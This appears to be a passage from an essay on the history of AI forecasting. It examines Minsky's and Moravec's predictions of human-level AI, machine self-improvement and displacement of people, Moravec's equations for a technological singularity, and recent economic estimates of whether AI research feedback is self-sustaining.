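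In *Smart Machines*, a more sober account of his career from about the same time, Minsky (1996) says that theoretical progress in AI began to slow in the late 1970s and that it was still almost impossible to get two different AI programs to work together. He gives no date for human-level AI and does not forecast self-improvement. He names Vinge among his friends, so he had probably met the idea of the singularity by then. That makes this omission slightly more informative than the one in 1967, though a writer looking back on his own research has no particular reason to mention a friend's theory.

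### Which definitions the texts meet

| Text | Level of machine | Date | Self-improvement loop | Speed | Control and foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 article | Superior to people | None | Yes | "Rapid" | Control in doubt |
| 1967 book | Close to human | Within a generation | None mentioned | None given | No claim |
| 1970 interview (disputed) | Average, then genius, then "incalculable" | 1973 to 1978 | Yes | Months | People may lose control for good |
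| 1982 essay | Possibly better than people | "A long time" away | Possible, if people choose to build it | None given | Nobody can tell where the work will lead |
| 1994 essay | A million times faster than people | None | None stated | None given | Little sense in "us" and "them" |

If the *Life* interview is accurate, it meets the strict definition of a singularity claim, which requires an intelligence explosion. The 1966 article probably meets it too. It describes a self-improvement loop, a rapid process and machines superior to people, but Minsky doesn't say how superior they will be. A very strict reader could insist that he specify this, although it would be odd to expect beings only slightly cleverer than people to change human aspirations "utterly". The other three texts don't meet the strict definition. The 1982 essay comes closest, but it leaves open whether people will start the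 loop.

Vinge's broader definition, which requires only smarter-than-human minds, also covers the 1994 essay and perhaps the tentative remark of 1961. The 1982 essay is again borderline, because Minsky only raises the possibility of machines better than people. If accelerating change is enough, the 1966 article and the interview count, and the 1994 essay probably does too, since a world in which factories double every week would change very quickly. The 1967 passage meets none of the definitions. Minsky writes there of "a new technological revolution", but a revolution need not keep speeding up.

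In a 1966 article published under his own name, Minsky described the self-improvement loop and doubted whether people could keep control of superior machines. Anyone who wants to call him an early singularity thinker can therefore rely on that article without the interview. Only the interview gives the three-to-eight-year date, says that machines would go from average to incalculable intelligence in months, and mentions the spiral and the pets. In the 1966 article, Minsky said it was hard to tell how close the threshold was.

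## What Moravec forecast, and how much of it depended on self-improvement

Hans Moravec built robots, first at Stanford University and from 1980 at Carnegie Mellon University. He thought the computers of the 1970s were about a million times too slow for human-level AI, whatever program they ran, whereas Minsky thought it just possible that a 1950s computer with the right program could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Moravec therefore based his date for human-level AI on when computers would be as powerful as a brain. He also wrote about machines that improve machines, sometimes in nearly the same terms as Good, but he mostly described this as happening after human-level AI arrived.

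### From the retina to a date

Moravec estimated the computing power of the retina, scaled it up to the whole brain, and used the falling cost of computing to estimate the year in which that much power would be affordable. He chose the retina because biologists understood it unusually well and because he had spent years programming robots to do similar work.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the fullest version of Moravec's hardware estimate. The retina makes ten million detections a second, because it detects edges and movements in about a million small patches of the image roughly ten times a second. An efficient robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs to carry out a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain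 takes 100 trillion instructions a second.

The weakest step is the scaling, because the rest of the brain may do more or less computing per gram than the retina. Moravec accepted this and didn't know whether it made his total too high or too low. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Sandberg preferred to scale by the number of neurons, and the brain has only about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's total might be ten to a hundred times too small. This seems to be a slip, since a smaller ratio would mean that Moravec's total was too large. Sandberg also counted the signals that pass between groups of cells in the cortex, which gave a total a hundred times higher than Moravec's. These methods give totals from 1 trillion to 10,000 trillion operations a second.

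Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its special chips did the work of a computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, about one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction, and one-third or one-three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

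Even a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than seven years if computing power per dollar doubles every two years. The choice of doubling time can matter just as much. By Moravec's figures, computing power per dollar doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

In a reply to Hanson, another of the commentators, Moravec worked through an example that starts with a computer running 100 million instructions a second. To match a brain, it has to reach 100 trillion, a millionfold increase that takes twenty doublings. That means 20 years if power doubles every year, 30 years if it doubles every 18 months, and 40 years if it doubles every two years. Counting from 1999, the computer would match a brain in 2019, 2029 or 2039.

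Moravec worked out only the 20-year case for Hanson. In *Rise of the Robots*, a popular 1999 article, he wrote that closing the millionfold gap at the present pace would take about 30 or 40 years. Those figures fit the two older doubling times, although he had just said that computing power was now doubling every year. The article's dates therefore don't depend on the fast growth of the 1990s continuing.

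### Why the estimate and the date kept changing

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how his forecasts had changed over thirty years.

| When | Operations a second | Kind of machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
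| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (1998) | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first figure came from comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. For *Mind Children*, Moravec started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons. For *Robot*, he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The later forecast required a machine ten times as powerful at a tenth of the cost, but the date hardly changed because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

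Moravec's forecast moved from 1984 to 2030, mostly because he gave up expecting anyone to pay for an early machine. The first date was for a national project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, and the last was for a home computer. The computing power he thought necessary rose a hundredfold, while the price of the machine he had in mind fell more than a millionfold.

His recollection makes the early forecasts look a little more cautious than they were. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), an essay he revised in 1978, he expected a machine as powerful as a brain to cost about a million dollars within ten years. He estimated that $1,000 would already buy a computer somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, and that a million of these, costing a billion dollars, could match a brain. He expected prices to fall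 a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors went into cars and washing machines, and tenfold in the next five.

The price of computing did not fall as fast as the forecast assumed. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, as Moravec later said, it rose about a hundredfold in ten years, not a thousandfold. The forecast's optimism came from the assumed fall in price and had nothing to do with self-improving machines.

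### Hardware dates and dates for intelligent machines

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program, so the date when such hardware arrives is only the earliest likely date for human-level AI. Readers who quote Moravec often confuse the two dates. In his 1976 essay, he treated them as the same on the assumption that software would keep pace with hardware.

Moravec separated the date for sufficient hardware from the date for intelligent machines more clearly in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978). A supercomputer then cost about $10 million, and he thought 10,000 of them with the right program could be as intelligent as a person, at a total cost of $100 billion. The cost of computing was falling tenfold every five years, so after twenty years a single $10 million machine would be enough. That put the hardware in about 1998, but Moravec expected "truly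 smart machines" only by 2010.

He based the later date on the history of life. He estimated that about 300 million years passed between the first neuron and the worm, another 300 million between worms and simple vertebrates, and 300 million more between those and people. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and partly intelligent machines by 1980, so another thirty-year step led to 2010. He was also encouraged that evolution had produced intelligence several times in separate lines of animals. Octopuses, for example, are more closely related to clams than to people, but they can learn to open a container to get food.

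Intelligence has evolved repeatedly, which is a fair reason to think that it requires no extremely improbable leap. The dates are much less convincing, because they depend on which animal each machine is compared to. The analogy puts the computers of 1980 level with simple vertebrates, but in 1998 Moravec wrote that computers had barely matched the mentality of an insect.

Moravec's 1998 paper gives two dates for hardware powerful enough for human-level AI. The largest supercomputers already ran a few trillion instructions a second, and he expected their successors to be more than powerful enough within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person could do. He therefore based his forecast on when a powerful enough computer would cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030.

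Hanson questioned whether hardware was the main obstacle. Moravec had argued that AI seemed to stand still between 1960 and 1990 because its researchers had only computers that ran about a million instructions a second. As evidence, he pointed to fields such as vision, speech recognition and chess, where programs had improved as computers got faster. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much computing power. These researchers thought their own fields were limited by how much a program knew, which a faster computer would not change.

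Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as enormous knowledge. He still thought computing power determined the pace of progress "under current circumstances", and he expected a commercial robot industry to gather much of the knowledge. He thus partly conceded the objection, since that knowledge could not be gathered until the industry existed.

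The hardware forecast looks better than most forecasts in this field. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the expected price of computing in the 2030s "remarkably accurate", though this is a list of interview questions written with the help of language models, not a study. A better point, from a question that a language model suggested, is that Moravec mainly estimated the computing power needed to *run* a mind, whereas modern AI also uses huge amounts to train one. He partly anticipated this in 1998, when he suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers. But he did not add the time needed for this thousandfold increase, which is ten more doublings, to his forecast date.

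### The timetable of robot generations

In the 1999 article, Moravec divided the path to human-level AI into four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines that could do many physical jobs. He dated only the first and last generations, though *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) had given a decade for each generation.

| Generation | Comparable animal | Instructions a second (1999) | Date in 1991 | Date in 1999 | Main ability |
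|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5 billion | 2000–2010 | 2010 | Follows fixed programs |
| Second | Mouse | 100 billion | 2010–2020 | None | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | Monkey | 5 trillion | 2020–2030 | None | Rehearses tasks in a simulation |
| Fourth | Human | 100 trillion | 2030–2040 | 2040 | Reasons and generalises |

In 1991, Moravec illustrated four generations of robots with the example of chopping beef in a kitchen. A first-generation robot that bangs its elbow on a cabinet keeps doing so until someone changes its program. A second-generation robot gradually learns to use its other hand. A third-generation robot imagines the job many times beforehand and gets it right when it starts to cook. The fourth generation adds a reasoning program, and Moravec expected conventional AI research to have made such programs superhuman by then.

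Moravec does not explain how he reached 2040, but the hardware figures give almost the same date. Going from 5 billion to 100 trillion instructions a second takes a little over fourteen doublings, which would end in 2039 if they started in 2010 and took two years each. If power doubled every year, the fourth generation could arrive in 2024. Moravec therefore seems to have assumed the older, slower doubling time of two years, and that software would be ready whenever the hardware was.

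According to the article's subtitle, robot brains will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. In the text, Moravec gives 2040 as the date for a machine with human intellectual abilities and expects robots to surpass people "well before 2050". People who quote 2050 as his date for human-level AI are probably relying on the subtitle.

### What the machines do after they arrive

*Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977) is subtitled "How to Get There From Here and What to do Afterwards". Most of Moravec's essays have the same two parts, and the self-improvement loop appears mainly in the second.

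In the last part of the 1976 essay, Moravec supposes that machines are only as clever as people. Even then, they would have large advantages, because they would cost less to make and maintain, work without tiring, and survive in places such as deep space. Most significantly, in his view, people could employ them as programmers and engineers to improve the software and hardware "which make them what they are". Each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last. He sees no reason for this to stop at the human level, and he thinks people would "simply be outclassed", however benevolent the machines were.

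This is a full self-improvement loop. It starts earlier than Good's, because the first machines only need to be as good at engineering as human engineers. But Moravec doesn't say how fast it would run. Successive generations that become "increasingly smarter" could take months or decades, or could stall as in forecast E.

The same essay describes a weaker loop that begins before machines reach human level. With more computing power, researchers could try crude programs and use the best ones as tools, and the tools would speed up the research that improved them. Moravec imagined "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". People would still direct the work, but the machines would do more and more of it.

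The 1978 essay comes closest to describing an intelligence explosion. Moravec wrote that evolution took about 100 million years between significant changes, whereas machines were making similar advances in decades. He expected the rate to "quicken further" once multitudes of cheap machines worked as programmers and engineers. Later, super-intelligent machines would apply their discoveries to making themselves smarter. They would "explode into the universe", leaving people behind.

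The word "explode" refers here to expansion through space, so it does not show whether Moravec forecast an intelligence explosion. But he also wrote that the rate of intellectual growth would rise when machines reached and surpassed human intelligence. Whether this amounts to an intelligence explosion depends on how long the process takes. Since human engineers had been making great progress within decades, and he expected the machines to go faster, a reader could reasonably infer that it would take decades at most.

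Chalmers recalls that *Mind Children* discusses an intelligence explosion. In it, Moravec expected that robots fifty years later would see and move roughly as well as people but reason astonishingly better. He also expected such robots to change a great deal from one generation to the next. He thought it would matter little in the long run whether people remained closely involved.

The title expresses Moravec's view that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants. In *The Universal Robot*, he explains that people inherit both genes, through DNA, and culture, through example, language, books and machines. Culture evolves much faster, and with a fully intelligent robot it can continue without human bodies. He called such machines "the children of our minds" because they would learn human skills and take on human values. He gave no technical reason to expect them to keep those values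 as they evolved.

In Moravec's forecast, people who did not want to fall behind could have their minds transferred to computers, in an operation he described in 1976. A robot surgeon simulates a clump of about 100 neurons and wires the simulation into the patient's brain. The patient, who is awake, switches between the neurons and the simulation to check that nothing changes. The surgeon then removes the clump and moves on to the next, until the whole mind is running on the computer. The patient can now think a thousand times faster. The self-improvement loop is also open to people this way, because the patient can "examine, modify, improve and extend" the program that he or she has become.

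Moravec says much less about the loop in his two papers of the 1990s. In *The Universal Robot*, machines run companies and do the research, and "rapidly evolving machines" expand into space. They presumably design their successors, but Moravec does not describe the process or say how each gain speeds up the next. In the 1999 article, robot scientists work "rapidly and increasingly effectively", and he says that by 2050 they will have discovered most of the scientific knowledge that exists by then. If they start work in about 2040, scientific knowledge would have to more than double in ten years. That is fast, but Moravec does not say in the article that the robot scientists study how to make better robots.

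None of these texts gives a growth rate for machine intelligence. Moravec worked on that problem elsewhere, with equations.

### What remains without the loop

We can test how much each forecast depends on self-improvement by assuming that machines never take over the work of improving machines and that human engineers continue at their past pace. We then check whether human-level AI would still arrive on the date Moravec gave, and whether it would still displace people.

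Moravec's forecast date mostly holds without self-improvement. In his example for Hanson, 1,000 human researchers, with no machine researchers, produce AI with full human performance in year 20. Moravec also calculated the effect of dismissing most of the researchers and spending the savings on faster computers for the rest. AI could then arrive in year 17 with 125 researchers, or in year 14 with ten, though he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. The example is helpful because it includes the limits on human labour but no self-improvement loop to get around them.

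Part of the forecast in the 1978 essay did depend on self-improvement. Moravec expected that by about 1998 a general-purpose machine with the power of a brain would cost $10 million, and that special-purpose machines would cost only a year's salary. They would be cheaper because he thought special hardware could be about a thousand times as efficient. Designing it by hand would take too long, so he relied on computers to help design circuits and to get better at it as they got smarter. Without that help, the price of the general-purpose machine would still fall tenfold every five years, making it a thousand times cheaper after another fifteen years, in about 2013.

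Machines also contributed to some extent to the cost curve itself. Moravec noted in 1998 that computer designers had replaced their drafting boards with workstations and automated more and more of the steps, and that the time needed to produce a new generation of computers had fallen from two years to less than nine months. In December 2000, he wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that steady engineering effort should support exponential growth in robots' complexity, especially as people handed more of the design search to machines.

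It makes more sense for the test to remove only the step in which machines replace the engineers. Removing every kind of computer assistance would also remove the last few decades of the trend, and nobody could say what date was left. With only that step removed, the 1999 date stands, since it fits a doubling time of two years, the rate before most of this automation.

Moravec's forecast that machines would displace people is also largely independent of self-improvement, because he argues for it before he mentions self-improvement. In the 1978 essay, machines "merely as clever" as people already have enormous advantages. He imagines robot factories in the asteroids that would build more robot factories, even before machines reached human competence. These factories do not depend on self-improvement, because copying a machine does not improve it.

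An example shows why copying might be enough. Suppose a human settlement in space doubles in size every 35 years and a machine settlement doubles every five. After 35 years, the human settlement is twice its original size and the machine settlement is 128 times its original size. The machine settlement has grown 64-fold relative to the human one without the machines becoming more intelligent.

Moravec also did not think people could prevent this by refusing to build the machines. He argued that countries and companies that automated would become richer and stronger than those that did not, and would eventually replace them. This argument does not depend on the loop either, although it assumes that rivals cannot agree to stop.

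Whether machines displace workers depends more on price than on ability. If a machine as capable as a person cost $10 million, interest at 5% would come to $500,000 a year, and most employers would be better off hiring a person. If it cost $1,000, very few would. In the 1978 forecast, cheap machines depend partly on automated design, so removing the self-improvement loop delays displacement by about fifteen years but does not prevent it.

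By 1999, Moravec was forecasting companies with no human employees or investors, and people living like the comfortably retired. Robots that outperform people at every job would be enough to produce this outcome, and human engineers could have built them. He expected people to keep an important role in writing the laws that governed the companies, so they would keep some control.

It is less clear whether people would still be "outclassed" without the self-improvement loop. Moravec had one argument for superhuman machines that doesn't need it. He asked what a really big computer would be like if a pocket calculator can out-think a person. Such a computer could certainly run many human-level minds at once, or one very fast, but Vinge would call that only weakly superhuman. Without the loop, human engineers would have to write the better programs needed for minds of a better kind.

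Without self-improvement, there is no longer a reason to expect progress to speed up after machines reach the human level. The machines of 2050 might be only somewhat better than those of 2040.

| Text | Machines improving machines | What remains without the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay (revised 1978) | As programmers and engineers, at no stated pace | Human-level machines in about ten years if software keeps pace; machines outgrow human settlements in space |
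| 1978 essay | The same, and progress quickens | Smart machines by 2010; displacement, perhaps fifteen years later |
| *The Universal Robot* (1991) | Implied | Human-level machines by 2040; they replace people in "every essential task" |
| *Rise of the Robots* (1999) | Robot scientists, but no clear loop | Human-level machines by 2040; companies without people |

Moravec's 1978 essay probably meets the strict definition of a singularity claim. Without the self-improvement loop it certainly would not, and it would be closest to forecast B, in which human engineers gradually make better machines. Removing the loop changes the two later texts very little, which suggests that by the 1990s Moravec could argue for displacement without it.

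### "The Universal Robot" beside Vinge's essay

The arts festival Ars Electronica published Moravec's *The Universal Robot* in its 1991 programme. NASA later printed an almost unchanged version, probably in the same 1993 proceedings as Vinge's essay on the singularity. Neither version contains the word "singularity". Moravec had finished the paper by July 1991, so he can't have left the word out in response to Vinge's essay, though Vinge had been using it in print since 1983.

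Vinge and Moravec both expected machines to overtake people within about half a century, and both expected some people to join the machines by modifying their own minds. Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence by about 2023, whereas Moravec expected robots with most human abilities in the 2030s and machines that could replace people from about 2050.

They disagreed more about what would happen around that time. Vinge described an intelligence explosion that might be over in days or months. Moravec described one robot generation per decade, each with its own skills and customers, and did not say that the pace would jump when the fourth arrived. He also did not mention Good, whose argument Vinge quoted at length. Moravec's paper therefore contains, at most, premises from which a reader could infer an intelligence explosion.

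Vinge also doubted that people could foresee what lay beyond the change, whereas Moravec described it. In his forecast, production moves to the rest of the solar system, and the machines pay for the Earth to remain a nature preserve where people live in comfort. He did not expect those people to understand much, and imagined the machines trying to describe their discoveries to them in "baby-talk". This resembles Vinge's prediction barrier, though Moravec thought he could still forecast the general outline.

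## What growth equations say about the line between steady progress and a singularity

Moravec put the idea of machines that improve machines into equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (February 1999). He relates the world's knowledge (W) to the speed of its computers (V), and works out how both grow if people, computers or a mixture of the two do the research.

The main assumption is that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. Moravec wrote this as V = exp(W), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power W, where V is computer speed and W is knowledge. He chose units that make other constants unnecessary. Ten more units of knowledge make computers about 22,000 times as fast.

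If a constant number of people do all the research without help, knowledge W grows at a steady rate, with dW/dt = 1 and so W = t. Speed V then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, with V = exp(t). If speed doubles every two years, one unit of time is about 2.9 years.

If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

- dW/dt = V = exp(W)
- Dividing by exp(W) gives exp(-W) dW = dt.
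- Integrating both sides gives -exp(-W) = t, with the starting point of t chosen to make the constant zero.
- Therefore V = exp(W) = -1/t.

Time here is negative and counts up to zero. Speed V is 1/8 at t = -8, 1/4 at t = -4 and 1/2 at t = -2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so V becomes infinite at t = 0, which is a mathematical singularity.

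Moravec thought the most realistic case was a mixture in which people keep working at a steady pace and computers add to their work, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution, V = 1/(exp(-t) - 1), also becomes infinite at t = 0. With a two-year doubling time, nine years before the singularity computers contribute only about 5% as much as people do, and the curve looks almost exactly like Moore's law. The two contributions become equal only two years before the singularity.

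The equations show that Moravec had considered a self-improvement loop and thought it realistic, although *Rise of the Robots*, from the same year, doesn't clearly include one. But V measures the speed of computers, not their intelligence, so runaway growth in V is not quite an intelligence explosion.

### The assumption behind the infinity

Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge discussed the equations by email. Kurzweil objected to V = exp(W) because he did not think speed would rise exponentially with knowledge. Moravec conceded that the assumption was "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent inventions, such as a faster way to sort data, a simpler processor design and a smaller circuit. If each doubles a computer's speed, all three make it eight times as fast. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and then the effects don't multiply. Searching a growing stock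 of knowledge may also take more and more computing.

Moravec therefore tried weaker assumptions, but the infinity remained even when he replaced W in the formula with its square root or fourth root. If computers do all the research and W starts at zero, the infinity arrives after 1 unit of time with the original formula, 2 units with the square root and 24 with the fourth root. It disappears if speed is proportional to knowledge (V = W), because dW/dt = W gives ordinary exponential growth.

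V = W^2 already produces an infinity, though he had expected anything between V = W and V = W^2 to stay finite as well. The assumption isn't extravagant, since it holds if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. With the steady human contribution added, dW/dt = 1 + W^2. The solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. Just after that point, tan(t) is a huge negative number. Knowledge can't be negative, so the equation no longer describes anything real.

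In 1999 Moravec could not find where between V = W and V = W^2 the infinity first appears.

### The 2003 revision

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the answer with a single quantity, x, that drives its own growth:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

In the equation dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n), the exponent is 2 when n is 1 and 1.1 when n is 10, and it gets closer to 1 as n increases. If x starts at 1, the solution is (n/(n-t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. Growth is exponential only when the exponent is exactly 1, and any exponent even slightly above 1 makes x infinite at a finite time.

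Comparing n = 10 with plain exponential growth shows how similar the two can look at first.

| Time (t) | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 9.31 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 9,765,625 |
| 10 | 22,026 | Infinite |

At t = 1 the two curves differ by less than 6%, and few measurements of technological progress are that precise. If the doubling time starts at two years, t = 1 is almost three years away, and by then the doubling time on the faster curve has fallen only to about 22 months. That curve reaches infinity after 29 years. Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that nobody could use early data to tell such curves apart.

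Early data can't determine when growth becomes infinite either. If the exponent is 1.05 instead of 1.1, this happens at t = 20, about 58 years from the start. A forecaster would have to measure the exponent very accurately to predict the date.

Researchers are now trying to tell the curves apart with data on AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to four measures of what AI systems can do, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. It compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem in steps before they answer. The results are much weaker evidence for a hyperbola than for acceleration, because a new kind of model could raise the pace once and then leave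 it at the new level.

### Fast growth that never becomes infinite

Moravec also tried dx/dt = x(1 + log x), in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of x. The logarithm grows very slowly, reaching only about 14 when x is a million. The solution is still exp(exp(t) - 1), an exponential of an exponential, which Moravec called "vastly fast". But x is finite at every date, so there is no mathematical singularity.

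At t = 5 this quantity is already near 10^64, far more than the roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth, while the curve with exponent 1.1 has reached only 1,024. That curve becomes infinite at t = 10, but it doesn't overtake until less than 10^-900 of a unit of time remains. For almost the whole period, anyone living through both processes would find the one without a singularity far more dramatic.

Growth that leads to a singularity can also look steady for a long time. With an exponent of 1.001, growth becomes infinite at t = 1,000. If the doubling time starts at two years, that is almost 2,900 years away, and for the first few centuries the growth would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential. A mathematical singularity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an intelligence explosion.

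A general test determines whether a growing quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose x grows at the rate dx/dt = f(x), where f(x) is always positive. A small increase dx then takes a time of dx/f(x), so the total time x needs to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) from its starting value to infinity. If the integral is finite, x becomes infinite after that length of time; otherwise, x stays finite at all times.

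| Growth rule f(x) | Integral of 1/f(x) from 1 to infinity | What happens to x |
|---|---|---|
| x | Infinite | Grows exponentially |
| x^1.1 | 10 | Becomes infinite at t = 10 |
| x(1 + log x) | Infinite | Grows as exp(exp(t) - 1) |
| x(1 + log x)^2 | 1 | Becomes infinite at t = 1 |

Squaring the logarithmic factor makes the solution become infinite in finite time again. Moravec then multiplied the rule by further factors, each equal to 1 plus the logarithm of the one before. Every new factor added one more exponential to the solution, but none of these solutions became infinite in finite time. He wondered about an endless product of such factors, and imagined a function "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity". No such function exists, because the endless product is infinite for any x above 1. There is also no fastest growth rule that avoids a singularity, because any rule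 that avoids one can be made slightly faster and still avoid it.

The test gives a definite answer for an equation, but measurements can't settle the question for the real world, because the answer depends on how f(x) behaves as x grows without limit and measurements cover only a finite range. A technology might follow the rule x^1.1 until it had improved a trillionfold and then slow to an ordinary exponential. Given the physical limits on computers, some slowdown of this kind has to happen eventually.

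### Whether research by machines breaks the curve

Moravec thought existing trends would break when machines took over the research, while Kurzweil thought they would continue.

Moravec's mixed equation shows how a break in the trend could happen. For decades humans contribute nearly everything, so the trend reflects the steady pace of human work. Once machines contribute more than humans, the old trend is no longer a guide to future progress. However, the equation assumes that the past trend came entirely from human work. By Moravec's own account, computers were already helping to design computers, so their help would already be part of the trend.

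This supports Kurzweil, who traces the same kind of feedback to biological evolution. It doesn't prove him right, because machines that assist people still have to wait for them, which is a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Complete automation would remove that bottleneck, and the earlier trend doesn't show what would happen next. Moravec's position is therefore more plausible for complete automation, and Kurzweil's is more plausible for everything before it.

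Moravec and Kurzweil agreed that "singularity" is a metaphor. Neither they nor Vinge expected an infinite amount of anything. The equations that Moravec named after Vinge's singularity do reach infinity, so they describe something stronger than Vinge claimed.

### Diminishing returns and economic growth

In November 1999 Moravec's equations came up on a mailing list that Finney and Hanson both used. Finney had recently posted similar mathematics, but he doubted the version in which computing power grows as the square of knowledge. He thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would cause "friction" losses.

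The strength of Finney's objection depends on which of Moravec's assumptions it is applied to. Suppose that because of diminishing returns, knowledge (W) grows at a rate equal to only the square root of computing power. If computing power is W^2, knowledge then grows at rate W, which is exponential growth and never reaches infinity in finite time. If computing power is exp(W), knowledge still becomes infinite in finite time, but takes twice as long. Finney was objecting to the more modest assumption, W^2, and his objection works against it if returns diminish at least as steeply as a square root.

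Another subscriber, Bill Brown, replied that returns would not diminish any time soon. He said that making faster computers was more like making factories more efficient than like making faster aeroplanes, because engineers can get around physical limits in many different ways.

Hanson thought the more serious problem was that people who played with such equations were trying to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. Anyone can write down equations with or without singularities, but the best guides to the future are those that already explain past growth. Economists usually assume diminishing returns to each factor of production on its own, such as machinery, population or education, but leave open whether returns increase when all the factors grow together.

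In his example equation, the growth of output depends on each factor raised to a power below 1. If the powers add up to more than 1, increasing all the factors together brings increasing returns. The question is then whether computers turn a factor that used to be fixed into one that grows with the rest, and whether adding its power brings the total above 1.

Suppose growth depends on two factors, researchers and equipment, each raised to the power 0.6. If the number of researchers is fixed and equipment grows in line with output, output grows as dY/dt = Y^0.6. It rises about sixteenfold in five units of time, and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Now suppose machines can do the researchers' work, so that both factors grow in line with output. The powers add up to 1.2, the equation becomes Moravec's with n = 5, and output becomes infinite at t = 5, even though each factor has the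 same diminishing returns as before. Finney was therefore right to expect diminishing returns, but they don't rule out a singularity on their own.

Hanson's demand for evidence is harder to meet, because Moravec's equations show which assumptions produce an infinity but contain no data on whether those assumptions are true.

### Whether today's feedback can sustain itself

Economists have since combined the two approaches and applied them to AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This is a mathematical singularity, a much stricter condition than the usual one. Even growth to 10^64 would not meet it if the growth followed Moravec's double exponential.

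They mostly study a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (the computing power used to train a model) don't grow. This depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Percentage growth speeds up if 1% better technology raises the rate of improvement by more than 1%, and slows down if it raises the rate by less. The elasticity is the exponent in Moravec's 2003 equation, and the dividing line is again at 1. Moravec's double exponential is also self-sustaining, since its elasticity is always above 1, though it falls towards 1 as x grows.

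In their basic loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. To estimate its strength, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

- The return to research is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling every year.
- Capabilities rise by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.
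- The increase in research effort from each extra point on the index is almost unknown.

The product is above 1 only if the third number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

The paper then roughly estimates the actual productivity gain per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the paper concludes that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. In its view, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion, but the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the whole period could hide a higher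 recent value.

At 9% per point, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be to sustain an acceleration. If each gain leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, the total comes to about 2.3 times the original gain, so the loop can still double the pace of progress.

Other estimates put the loop much further from the threshold. Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The choice of survey could explain much of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of technical workers who reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures in place of the fourfold one, the loop would have to become about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

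Two of the people who wrote the paper called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also pointed out that people use "recursive self-improvement", like "singularity", to mean different things. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for full autonomy or for growth faster than exponential.

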